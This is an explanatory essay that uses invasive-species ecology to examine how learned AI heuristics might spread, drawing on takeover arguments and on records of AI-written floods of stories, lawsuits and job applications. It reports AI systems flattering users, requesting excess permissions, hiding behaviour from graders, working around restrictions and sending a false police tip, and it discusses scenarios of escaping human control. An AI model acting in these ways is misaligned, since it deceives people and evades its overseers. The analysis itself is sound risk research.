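
For the spiny water flea, a small predatory crustacean, the trigger was one unusually cold summer. In 2009, according to the University of Wisconsin's Center for Limnology, students on a field trip to Lake Mendota pulled up thousands of the fleas, which nobody had recorded there before. Remains in the lake's sediment showed that the species had been there for at least a decade, in numbers low enough to escape detection in as many as 200 plankton samples. The cold summer brought the water close to the temperatures the flea prefers in its native range, and billions hatched and laid eggs for the following year. The fleas have remained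 abundant since, even though the cold was temporary.

Plotting the logarithm of population size against time can separate the two kinds of lag. The line is straight if the population was growing steadily without being noticed, and it bends if conditions changed. The plot requires records from the years when the species was scarce, which rarely exist because few people track a species that nobody is worried about. Without them, a long harmless period may mean either that something is still holding the population down or that the population is growing but is still too small to notice.

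### Harm to other species

An enemy that people bring in can attack more than its target. Müller-Schärer and Schaffner (2008) write in *Classical biological control* that practitioners are expected to control the invader without harming other plants. In Australia, the cane toad, a generalist, failed to control its target and harmed other species. Specialists are safer, but their safety depends on which relatives of the target live nearby. The moth Cactoblastis eats only cacti, and Australia has no native cacti. But people also released it in the Caribbean in 1957, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacked native prickly pears, including an endangered species. A European weevil released against thistles in North America also attacked native thistles. Cases like these led the United States to tighten its approval process drastically. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2022), in *How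 Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, reviewed all known cases so that land managers could weigh the risks of biological control against its benefits.

Resident enemies can do indirect harm even when nobody has released new ones. *When the novelty wears off* calls this enemy spillover. A fast-growing invader with weak defences feeds many generalist insects or pathogens, which multiply and move on to the native plants. The invader can tolerate the damage because it regrows quickly, but slow-growing natives cannot.

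The paper shows this with a model of two plant species that do not compete. The native has a low growth rate but a high carrying capacity, the population size at which it stops growing when it has no enemies. The invader grows faster but has a lower carrying capacity. Without enemies, both species reach their carrying capacities and coexist. When enemies are present, the native can live alongside them, but once the invader arrives, the enemies increase and the native population falls sharply.

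The paper's units are arbitrary, but a simple version with made-up numbers shows how the decline happens. Let each plant species grow at a yearly rate per individual of

*r*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *L*

where *r* is now its growth rate when rare and free of enemies, *N* its population, *K* its carrying capacity and *L* the loss to enemies, which is proportional to the number of enemies and the same for both species. Let the enemies increase whenever there are more than 400 plants in total and decrease whenever there are fewer, so that the system settles at 400 plants. Give the native an *r* of 0.25 and a *K* of 1,000, and the invader an *r* of 1 and a *K* of 500.

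| Situation | Native plants | Invading plants | Loss to enemies (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enemies | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Enemies, before the invader arrives | 400 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Enemies, after the invader arrives | 22 | 378 | 0.24 |

The invader supports about 60 per cent more enemies than the native did alone. That raises the loss for both species to 0.24, which is nearly all of the native's maximum growth rate of 0.25 but only about a quarter of the invader's rate of 1. The native falls by about 95 per cent even though the invader takes no light, water or space from it. If the native could also grow at a rate of 1, it would fall from 400 plants to 267, so most of its decline comes from its slower growth.

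In the model, enemies attack both plants equally and only the food supply limits their numbers. If the enemies prefer the invader, or their own predators keep them scarce, the native suffers less. The paper predicts spillover mainly from invaders that are already widespread and bulky, since a sparse population cannot feed many extra enemies. It also cites experiments in which enemies harmed invaders growing on their own but had a neutral or even positive net effect on those growing among natives. Li and colleagues describe an eight-year field experiment in which insects helped Canada goldenrod invade because they preferred to eat its native competitors. This supports the idea that enemies can help an invader, but it does not confirm the build-up of enemies that the model describes.

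Adding a generalist enemy could therefore make an invasion worse, even if it damages every invading plant it finds. A suitable specialist avoids much of this risk, but finding and testing one takes time. An invader that grows by 0.49 per individual per year, as in the earlier example of enemy release, multiplies about 130-fold in ten years if nothing else limits it. A specialist introduced after ten years may still control the invader, as the moth controlled the prickly pear, but by then the invader may have displaced native species that will not return when the invader declines.

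## The argument that AI heuristics could spread in the same way

AI systems can also carry a behaviour from a place where something limited it to a place where nothing does. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools, such as browsing or running code, to complete a task. One that has learned to repeat a failed request may end up dealing with an office that has always relied on people giving up. The argument that such behaviours could run away has five premises:

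1. AI systems learn heuristics that gain access, resources, influence or volume (a large number of messages, requests or documents).
2. Where these heuristics formed, something checked them.
3. The institutions that adopt AI lack those checks.
4. The gains help the heuristics spread further.
5. People correct the problem more slowly than it grows.

The first three premises predict only a single jump. Suppose an office receives 100 appeals a week, and software that writes appeals raises this to 500. If nothing else changes, the number stays at 500 and the office can hire more staff. Growth continues only if premise 4 also holds, for example because successful appeals persuade more people to use the software. Whether the growth does much damage depends on premise 5. If appeals double every month from 100 a week, an office that takes a month to change its rules will face 200 a week by then,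 while one that takes a year will face about 410,000.

Correction may be slow. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a scenario in which people check an AI system's work carefully at first, then drop the checks to save money as months pass without a mistake. It adds that operators are more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one that their daily work depends on. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) likewise argues that once AI is part of core processes in government, finance or infrastructure, removing it becomes highly disruptive, and institutions find it easier to build on what they have. These arguments are plausible, but neither work measures how long correction takes.

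The ecological evidence suggests that the argument is probably weakest where it treats a missing check as evidence of danger. Almost every introduced species loses enemies, yet few become invasive. Likewise, almost every heuristic an AI system learns will meet different checks in use than in training, and most will probably never spread. A missing check is therefore weak evidence unless something also turns the heuristic's gains into further spread.

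### Harm without a plan

Many arguments about dangerous AI begin with a system that plans to acquire power because it recognises that power would help it reach its goal. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to conflate when they use this idea: that power would help with many goals, that many AI agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help most people, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the third claim.

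Even if he is right, the argument about heuristics is unaffected, because it does not require systems to value power or share a goal. One system might repeat requests, another might flatter its users, and a third might ask for more permissions than it needs, each because the behaviour once helped with some unrelated task. The brown tree snake emptied Guam's forests of birds without any such aim. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Hendrycks also stresses that behaviour can be selfish in its effects without selfish intent.

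The opposing view is that serious danger requires planning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what an AI system would need to seek power as it does in loss-of-control scenarios. It would have to make plans, carry them out consistently, and consider plans that involve escaping human control. It would also have to care about results far enough in the future to leave time to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might have no time to benefit from breaking into extra computers. Finally, an AI system would have to prefer seizing power to all its other options, even after allowing for the chance of failure and any reluctance about the steps involved. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation. He is less sure that seizing power would usually be their best option.

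*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, examines two standard stories. In one, an AI system behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. In the other, it comes to value reward itself and takes control to secure more. The essay argues that both stories depend on Consequentialist Planning, its term for having preferences about the future that stay the same from task to task and choosing actions to satisfy them. Useful work does not obviously require this. A system that has to get someone to a meeting next Thursday must plan as far as Thursday, but the goal can come from the request and end with it.

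These objections are about takeover, in which an AI system would have to gain control and keep it while people tried to take it back. A fixed rule would do badly at this. For example, a rule to ask again stops working if an office starts ignoring repeated requests, whereas a system that plans would look for another way in. Heuristics without planning are therefore less likely to cause the most extreme outcomes, and easier to stop once someone has found a countermeasure. Without a countermeasure, they could still do a lot of harm by overwhelming staff, using up shared resources or making honest messages hard to find.

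A heuristic can also adapt without the AI system planning it. People who profit from the heuristic can adapt it deliberately, for example by rewording their requests when an office begins to filter them. Selection can have a similar effect, because people copy the versions that get past the filter. In the same way, the descendants of rabbits that survived myxomatosis were more resistant to the disease. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AI systems will select most strongly for traits that escape control.

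The two views differ most over systems that do not plan coherently or that plan only for the short term. Carlsmith thinks developers could probably get a lot of useful work from such systems without the danger he describes. If the argument about heuristics is right, these systems would still need checks, but different ones.

### Who has compared AI to an invasive species

In the argument about heuristics, the invader is a behaviour and the institution is its habitat, so the behaviour can spread through the institution even if people remain in charge of every system that uses it. In most published versions of the comparison, AI systems are the invaders and people are the native species.

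Hendrycks bases his version of the argument on natural selection, which requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions as companies copy and adapt the most successful ones. Systems with weaker constraints will often do better, he argues, because an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. He writes that the resulting AIs would "act as an invasive species" and displace people. His closest example of a missing check is gut bacteria that multiply out of control after antibiotics kill other bacteria. These bacteria have lost competitors, as in Thellung's older version of the hypothesis.

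Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that Hendrycks offers only a verbal argument, although he could have used the many formal models in evolutionary biology and economics. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in *The Selfish Machine*, argues that AI systems did not go through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. That is a good reason not to assume that AI systems share animals' drives. It is a weaker objection to Hendrycks, whose argument is about which systems people will keep and copy from now on. It does not affect the argument about heuristics, which requires no survival instinct.

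*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the comparison to explain why people cannot rely on reaching a balance with AI far more capable than they are. Predators and prey can reach a balance because a predator harms itself if it hunts its prey to extinction, and because the two have different niches, or roles in the ecosystem. Developers design AI to do the work people do, so it would occupy the human niche. The argument concerns a superior competitor, which could displace the residents even if it had left no enemies behind.

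In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI systems that could evolve. They contrast a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction and decide which traits to favour, with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which that control erodes. They argue that in the second scenario, selfish replication reliably produces cheating and parasitism, even in very simple systems. TechRadar's article on the study was titled *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, but that phrase does not appear in the paper's abstract or in the account by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

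Critics of the paper question how far human control is likely to slip. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that, according to the paper, breeder-like control would make catastrophe less likely, though an evolving system could still escape and go feral. *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, from prior probability, reports that the philosopher Maarten Boudry published a reply, *Domesticated, not feral*, in the same journal in July 2026.

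Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, come closer to the formal treatment that Marginal Revolution asked for. They derive three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems, and discuss the indicators' limitations and possible implications for AI governance.

*Python Hunting*, a 2025 law review article by Stone and Stone, compares abandoned robots, such as driverless taxis, with the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released in Florida. In both cases there may be nobody to sue. Stone and Stone suggest licensing people who make or own high-risk AI, tagging each machine, requiring off switches, and paying bounties for removing escaped machines. They mention that the pythons have few natural predators, but most of their proposals address the lack of a responsible owner.

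Very little of this work relies on the absence of natural enemies to make its argument. The closest example is an online forum comment in a discussion of Carlsmith's draft report on power-seeking AI. According to the comment, many organisms, including bacteria and plants, tend to expand until they consume all available resources if no predators limit them. The comment doesn't discuss what would correspond to those predators for an AI system.

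### Rivals that settle down

Ecology can also support the more hopeful view that even powerful AI with different goals from ours would probably settle into a relationship of mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference with us. Most species that could harm each other do not fight to the end. Some benefit each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish mostly do, because conflict would be worse for them than keeping away. Many more are indifferent, as people are to most plankton. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) goes further, arguing that humans and AI could become so interdependent that selection acts on them as a single unit.

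Hendrycks replies, as do Bengio and colleagues, that cooperation depends on what each side can offer or threaten. In Hendrycks's example, algae living inside corals pass on up to 90 per cent of the organic material they make, in return for shelter and nutrients. He doubts people would have anything comparable to offer a much more capable AI. Bengio and colleagues expect a deal with a self-preserving AI system to last only until the system no longer needs it.

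Disasters are rare, as the hopeful view holds, and the high failure rate of introduced species supports this. But the evidence for that view comes mainly from species that have long lived alongside each other, which leaves out pairs in which one species eliminated the other. An introduced species has no long history with its neighbours, and neither does a new AI system. Indifference can also be destructive, as it has been for many rainforest species that people never set out to harm.

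The hopeful view depends on checks that may be missing for heuristics. Two animals avoid each other because fighting harms both. But an AI system that follows a rule to send another request loses almost nothing by doing so, so it has little reason to back off.

### Do AI systems learn such heuristics?

Bengio and colleagues identify two main ways that current training shapes an AI system's behaviour. In imitation learning, the system learns to answer as people would. In reinforcement learning, it tries different actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Imitation learning can teach heuristics for gaining something, such as flattery, bargaining and appeals to someone more senior, because people's writing contains plenty of them. Reinforcement learning can also teach such heuristics, because it can strengthen any habit that tends to come before success, including asking for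 more access than the task requires.

Thorstad describes two small experiments that show how this can happen. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as possible and caused deforestation in new surroundings. Heuristics can also gain influence. Hendrycks points out that if people reward answers they believe to be right, a system may learn to tell them what they already think. He adds that a product that only seems useful can still win more users.

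Thorstad doubts that such results tell us much about more capable systems, because language models have learned from far more varied material and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. When he asked the model GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But what a model says in a conversation is weak evidence of what it will do over hundreds of steps with real tools. Many of these heuristics are also reasonable in any single case. For example, it is reasonable to ask twice for a refund, but a system that understands this may still contribute to a million second requests.

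Even *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, which doubts that AI systems will develop lasting goals, considers a "narrow sycophant" as one possible result of training. Such a system would run on heuristics. It would seek approval, even through dishonest answers, wherever people were judging it, and elsewhere would fall back on behaviour that had earned reward before. Premise 1 is therefore the easiest to accept, if it means only that AI systems learn some heuristics of this kind. Many other heuristics, such as a rule for formatting dates, gain nothing that could help them spread.

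### What a heuristic's native range would be

Premise 2 requires that something limited the behaviour where it formed, not just that the behaviour was harmless there. The agent that hoarded keys meets this condition, because it learned to collect them where they were scarce, which limited how many it could take. The agent that cut down the trees faced no such limit where it learned, and trees were so plentiful there that fast chopping did no noticeable damage. Premise 2 is therefore false of the trees, although both behaviours became a problem only in new surroundings.

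The check must also have been weak enough for the heuristic to survive, because one that training had removed completely could not be released later. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that people with predatory tendencies usually hide them where others would punish them, so the tendencies persist. Similarly, if training penalises a behaviour only when graders notice it, a system could learn to hold back only when they are likely to notice.

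An AI heuristic's native range is harder to identify than an animal's. It could be the training environment, with its graders, time limits and simulated tasks. It could also be human society, where people developed the behaviours that AI systems copy, and where effort, fatigue, reputation and legal liability limited those behaviours. Which checks we expect to be missing depends on which of these we treat as the native range, as the example of persistence after refusal shows.

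Suppose first that an agent learned persistence in training, where many refusals were temporary faults, such as a web page that failed to load, and trying again often worked. If each exercise ended after 20 steps and the task itself took 15, the agent could retry at most five times, and a grader might also have taken off marks for pestering. An office then lets the same agent run for 2,000 steps with nobody grading it. The agent can now retry up to 1,985 times, and some of the refusals are deliberate decisions by officials. On this account, the short step limit and the grader limited retries in training, and both are missing in the office.

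Suppose that the agent copied persistence from people, and that each new request after a refusal has a 5 per cent chance of winning £100. Another request is then worth £5 on average. Most people value the evening it takes to write one at more than that, so they soon stop. An AI system learns from the requests, which do not show how long they took to write. Similarly, zebra mussel larvae travel without the parasites that burden the adults. Someone who can send requests for a penny each has reason to keep going.

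| | Chance that at least one request succeeds | Average requests the office handles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 further requests | 14% | 2.9 |
| Up to 60 further requests | 95% | 19 |

The figures assume that each request has an independent chance of success. In practice, an official with a good reason to refuse will probably refuse again, which lowers that chance and raises the number of requests the office has to handle.

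People's writing also shows them giving up, so an AI system that copied them closely might stop after three requests, as they did. The office could still be overwhelmed if software wrote again for every refused applicant. If only one in ten used to write again, the number of repeat requests would rise tenfold, even though the AI system was no more persistent than a person.

| | If persistence comes from training | If persistence comes from people |
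|---|---|---|
| What held it back | Step limits and graders | Effort, fatigue, reputation and liability |
| Sign that the check is missing | The agent retries far more often than it did in training | More people make requests, or each makes more than before |
| Where to expect trouble | Long tasks that nobody reviews | Offices that relied on requests taking effort |
| Check to restore | Limits on retries, and training in which some refusals are final | A fee or deposit for each request, or a named person who answers for it |

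Both accounts could be true of the same system, since developers commonly train language models first to imitate text and then by reinforcement. A model might copy persistence from people and then practise it on tasks where it usually works. The model could then lose both sets of checks when an institution adopts it, and restoring only one set might achieve little.

Because of this uncertainty, researchers could choose the native range to fit the result. If an AI system causes trouble, someone can nearly always find a check that existed in training or in human life and is now absent. Tests of enemy release had a similar weakness, because their results depended on which comparison ecologists chose. A study would count as evidence for premise 2 only if it stated, before looking at what happened in use, where the heuristic formed and what limited it there.

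Developers could test the training account the way ecologists tested the shrub that invaded Hawaii's forests, by removing the suspected check both in training and in the office where the model is used. If a step limit had held persistence down in training, lifting it there should sharply increase retries, while lifting the office's barely enforced limit should change little. Ecologists are often unsure of an introduced species' origins, but developers could avoid that doubt by running the same model in both places.

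The human account is harder to test because nobody can remove fatigue from people. The nearest substitute is to charge a fee for each request where AI has removed the effort of making one, and see whether the number of requests falls back. But a fee could work even if lost effort had not caused the rise, just as an Argentine moth controlled a cactus that had not spread by escaping that moth.

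## Institutions that relied on effort to limit volume

If effort helped limit people's persistence, institutions that accept submissions from anyone should have received many more once AI could write them. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) that this is happening everywhere. The difficulty of writing used to limit the number of submissions. AI removed that difficulty, and the people who have to read the submissions can't keep up.

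Premise 3 of the argument about heuristics concerns institutions that adopt AI. But a magazine or court that relied on the effort of writing to limit how much it received can lose that limit without adopting AI itself, because the people who write to it have started using AI.

Schneier and Sanders mostly give examples rather than measurements. In a second essay, *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026), they write that AI-generated papers are flooding academic journals and that code contributions from bots are overwhelming open-source developers, but they give no figures for either. Better records exist for a fiction magazine, the American federal courts and a freelance hiring site.

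### A magazine that had to close

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, accepts stories from anyone year-round. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had received a trickle of plagiarised stories since the start of the pandemic from people who wanted the fee without doing the writing. Some had used software to reword old stories, usually so badly that they were easy to spot.

Before October 2022, Clarke banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarised or machine-written stories, according to Fast Company Middle East. He banned 50 in December, just after ChatGPT's release, and nearly 120 in January. By noon on 20 February 2023, the magazine had received 500 machine-written stories and 700 legitimate ones that month, according to a news story reposted on RallyPoint. Clarke stopped accepting submissions that day.

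People had the same motive as before and still decided where to send the stories. Clarke (2023) noted in *A Concerning Trend* that websites and channels promoting ways to make money from writing tend to recommend magazines that are always open to submissions and pay well, and that these magazines were the most affected.

In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, Clarke (2026) counts 14,805 submissions to the magazine in 2025, excluding those that led to bans. That is about 130 a month more than in 2024, and a similar rise in stories he suspected of involving AI accounts for the whole increase. Clarke maintains that the magazine has never published an AI-generated story. If so, AI submissions increased without earning anything there, because the promise of easy money was enough to attract new people. This differs from Premise 4, which holds that a heuristic's actual gains help it spread.

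### Lawsuits without lawyers

A person who sues in an American federal court without a lawyer has to explain why the court has jurisdiction, name a legal theory and set out facts that support it. This used to be too hard for most people. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11 per cent of cases involved someone without a lawyer, and the share barely changed even during the Great Recession.

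| Fiscal year | Cases involving someone without a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 |
| 2023 | 27,370 |
| 2024 | 31,478 |
| 2025 | 41,490 |

By 2025 the share had reached 16.8 per cent, while the number of cases with lawyers on both sides had stayed about the same. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports a similar rise among plaintiffs, from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent.

Several details point to AI as the cause. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court. It was concentrated in types of case, such as civil rights, where much of the work is setting out what happened, and it was almost absent from patent disputes. It was also nationwide, with the 2025 figure higher than in every year before 2023 in all but six states. Shah and Levy ran random samples of complaints through an AI detector, which flagged one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022,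 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026.

This evidence does not prove that AI caused the rise in filings by people without lawyers, because everyone gained access to AI at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, suggests that growing consumer debt and defaults may have contributed. But people sued by their creditors would appear as defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly, so AI is more likely to be the main cause.

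Shah and Levy explain the rise with a model in which people sue when they expect to gain more than the cost in money and effort. In a simplified version, 1,000 people have claims spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and filing costs each of them $900. Only the 100 people with claims above $900 file. If AI lowers the cost by 11 per cent, to $800, the number of cases doubles to 200. Even if filing cost nothing, there could be no more than 1,000 cases.

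On this account, filings should jump to a new level and stay there. They were still rising in 2025, but gradual adoption of AI would be enough to cause that, so the national figures don't show whether each successful lawsuit encourages others.

Filers may copy one another, as they seem to have done in Vermont. Cases filed there without lawyers rose from about 45 a year before 2022 to more than 1,100 in 2024, according to Kim (2026), in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*. Many came from immigration applicants challenging delays. A popular Reddit post from December 2024 explained how to draft such a case with an AI assistant, pay a lawyer $150 to polish it and file it in Vermont. The post appeared too late to have caused most of that year's cases, so its author was probably describing a method that was already spreading.

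The model also predicts that the new claims will be weaker on average, since they were not worth filing before. Shah and Levy found little sign of this. Among cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 60 per cent before AI and 63 per cent after it, while settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent. However, in *Artificial Access to Justice* (2026), Cohen-Sasson found that complaints flagged as AI-written were more likely to be dismissed. Both results could be right, since flagged complaints are a minority. If Shah and Levy's result also holds for slower cases, the effort of drafting kept people out of court but did little to separate strong claims from weak ones.

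### Job applications that lost their meaning

On Freelancer.com, effort helped separate good applicants from bad. Employers post small jobs there, and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the particular job.

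Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal generally tailored it more, and those who made this effort were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Employers therefore had good reason to prefer tailored proposals. Raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation, a typical difference between proposals, improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Economists call a tailored proposal a costly signal, which is informative because good workers find it easier to send than bad ones do.

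By 2024 the same improvement was worth only about $15, and a high score no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored higher when they had taken less time. The average job received 63 applications, up from 29.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the launch of that tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and an employer's reply weakened by 52 per cent. The decline was present by the end of the first month and was larger among experienced employers. This is stronger evidence that AI caused the change, because the researchers could see which workers had the tool and when they used it.

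The consequences for hiring are less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market without written signals, in which employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. They did not observe this shift in a real market, where proposals still have some value as signals. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion after the tool's launch. The simulated shift could still have occurred, since total hiring can stay the same while different people get the jobs.

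The economist Bo Cowgill argues in empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can make signals of skill more informative under some conditions, which could happen if more skilled people benefit more from it. On Freelancer.com, AI made workers' letters less informative because those who had written the least tailored letters improved the most.

### What the institutions did

| Response | Where | When | Result |
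|---|---|---|---|
| Close | *Clarkesworld* | Within three months of ChatGPT's release | Kept out honest authors too, for a few weeks |
| Filter, then read | *Clarkesworld* | The month after it closed | Still open, with much more work for the editor |
| Rely on other evidence | Employers on Freelancer.com | Within months | No measured change in hiring; newcomers may lose out |
| Charge or cap | Federal courts and Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | Numbers rose anyway |
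| Use AI in reply | Courts in Brazil | Before filings rose | AI-assisted filings increased |

Clarke's filter works because he makes the decisions himself. An automated check sends suspicious stories to a separate queue, where he reads each one, so the rest of his staff can concentrate on the ordinary queue. He bans an author only when he is certain, and he keeps changing the filter as the patterns shift. According to Clarke, the magazine has since coped with surges much worse than the one that closed it. Clarke edits the magazine and writes its submission software, and he built this tuned countermeasure in about a month.

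The courts have far less room to adapt. They can't refuse to hear cases, only Congress can add judges, and official guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions. So far, cases without lawyers take no longer to resolve than they did before the pandemic, but the number of documents, orders and other entries these cases generate in their first 180 days has risen by 158 per cent per court. If filings kept growing by 32 per cent a year, as they did between 2024 and 2025, they would double every two and a half years. According to Premise 5, people correct a problem more slowly than it grows. This was true of *Clarkesworld* for one winter and may become true of the courts, but resolution times don't yet show the predicted backlog.

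Fees and caps do not always restore the limit that effort once placed on volume. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, although courts can waive the fee for people who cannot pay. Freelancer.com capped monthly applications according to a worker's subscription. When it launched its AI tool, free members could send 6 a month and Plus members 100. Such caps limit how much each person sends, but not how many people send something. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the number of workers applying rose by 46 per cent after ChatGPT, while applications per worker rose by only 23 per cent. Shah and Levy's early analysis likewise suggests that most of the new lawsuits come from new filers. The effort required had mainly discouraged people from applying or suing at all, so a cap on repeat requests would not have prevented most of the increase.

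Using AI to read AI-written text can help institutions handle the volume, but Schneier and Sanders expect any advantage to be temporary because the other side has the same technology. The evidence from Brazil fits this, though it doesn't show that the courts' use of AI caused the extra filings.

### Who pays for the defences

Defences against AI-written submissions can harm honest people, much as enemy spillover from an invader harms native species. A magazine might receive 700 honest stories and 500 machine-written ones. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the machine-written stories and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones will flag 450 machine-written stories and 14 honest ones. If the editor tightens the filter so that it catches 98 per cent but wrongly flags 10 per cent, it will flag 490 machine-written stories and 70 honest ones. The stricter filter catches 40 more machine-written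 stories but wrongly flags 56 more honest ones.

A ban also harms honest authors more than people who submit generated stories. Someone who generated a story in a minute can generate another and send it elsewhere, while an honest author may have spent weeks on theirs. In the model of spillover between plants, the slow-growing native likewise suffered most from enemies that attacked both species equally. The comparison is limited because an editor can choose a gentler defence, whereas an invader's enemies multiply without anyone's decision. When *Clarkesworld*'s filter flags an honest story, the author usually just waits longer for a reply, from a few hours to a couple of weeks, and the magazine has published some of these stories.

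Detectors have also improved. In 2023 Clarke told Quartz that the available ones were "easily outwitted". The detector that Shah and Levy used wrongly flagged at most one complaint in 800 as machine-written. Schneier and Sanders nevertheless doubt that anyone can keep telling human from machine writing for long. A low error rate on legal complaints also may not carry over to fiction.

Closing channels may do more harm than false accusations, because it excludes people whom nobody has accused. Clarke warned in 2023 that editors might accept stories only from authors they knew, or block whole regions, which would hurt new and international authors. According to Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026), many publishers then closed to submissions indefinitely, and editors began to rely more on writers they trusted. Dealing with AI also derailed *Clarkesworld*'s plans to accept stories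 in other languages for short periods.

The same happened on Freelancer.com without any deliberate defence. After the AI tool arrived, tailored letters became less useful even to workers who wrote them without it, because employers couldn't tell the difference. Employers paid more attention to a worker's record on the site instead, and the link between reputation and replies strengthened by 22 per cent. A capable newcomer has no record and can no longer make up for it with a careful letter. Telling employers which workers used AI might restore some of the letter's value. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that recruiters who learned of AI use placed more value on good letters written by people.

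But the effort of writing also kept out people with good reasons to write. Schneier and Sanders point out that the rich have always been able to hire someone to write for them, and AI offers similar help to people who can't afford that, including researchers whose first language is not English. Kim describes Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, who gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those that people without lawyers write themselves. She also finds the AI-drafted arguments easier to follow, although some of these motions cite cases that don't exist. AI can therefore increase the number of documents while reducing the time each one takes to read.

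Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, and neither Shah and Levy nor Cohen-Sasson found that AI had made them more likely to win. Their opponents still have to pay to respond. Even so, some of the new cases end in settlements, and some plaintiffs may value being heard. A higher filing fee would reduce the number of cases, but it would be hardest on the people AI has most helped to reach the courts.

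### When the sender is not a person

In 2017, long before ChatGPT, the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public to comment on internet regulation. Broadband companies arranged for millions of fraudulent comments against regulation, and a 19-year-old student sent millions in favour. Simple software was enough to do this, so effort was already a weak check against anyone determined to get around it.

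Agencies could still defend themselves by dismissing general comments and concentrating on specific ones. This worked because few people had time to write a detailed comment, and nobody could write a million. AI can now make every comment specific. Schneier and Sanders cite a 2025 estimate that a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, involved AI. Many of these may have come from people with something real to report, so discarding all submissions that look AI-written would silence them too.

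*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) notes that some systems assume a human is on the other side, and that this assumption is eroding. It usually includes several narrower assumptions: that the sender gets tired, that one name means one person, that the sender knows what they sent, and that they have something to lose if it is false. In the floods of stories, lawsuits and job applications, only the first has clearly failed. People still chose to submit, and the institution could reject, ban or penalise them.

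An AI agent can also break the other expectations. In July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so the check on its content worked, but detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

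Anthropic, which develops Claude, described this kind of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most of the incidents, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Nothing suggests that this one false tip led to others, but it matters because the usual deterrent, fear of prosecution, could not prevent it. The model had no such fear, and the people responsible for it apparently did not know that it had sent anything. The police could make an agent's tips easier to trace by requiring everyone who submits a tip to prove their identity. But many witnesses come forward only because they can stay anonymous, and this requirement would drive them away.

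## Spread within populations of AI agents

The floods of stories, lawsuits and job applications grew because more people chose to submit them. Premise 4 of the argument about heuristics is the stronger claim that a behaviour's own gains help it spread. Among AI agents, this could happen in two ways. Running agents could copy a practice from one another, or agents could use what they gain to start more agents. Copying can spread a practice only to agents that already exist, but a population that adds its own members can keep growing until it runs out of computers. The clearest mathematical treatment is of growing populations. The best-documented case, an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, mainly involved a practice spreading between existing agents.

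### When a population of agents grows

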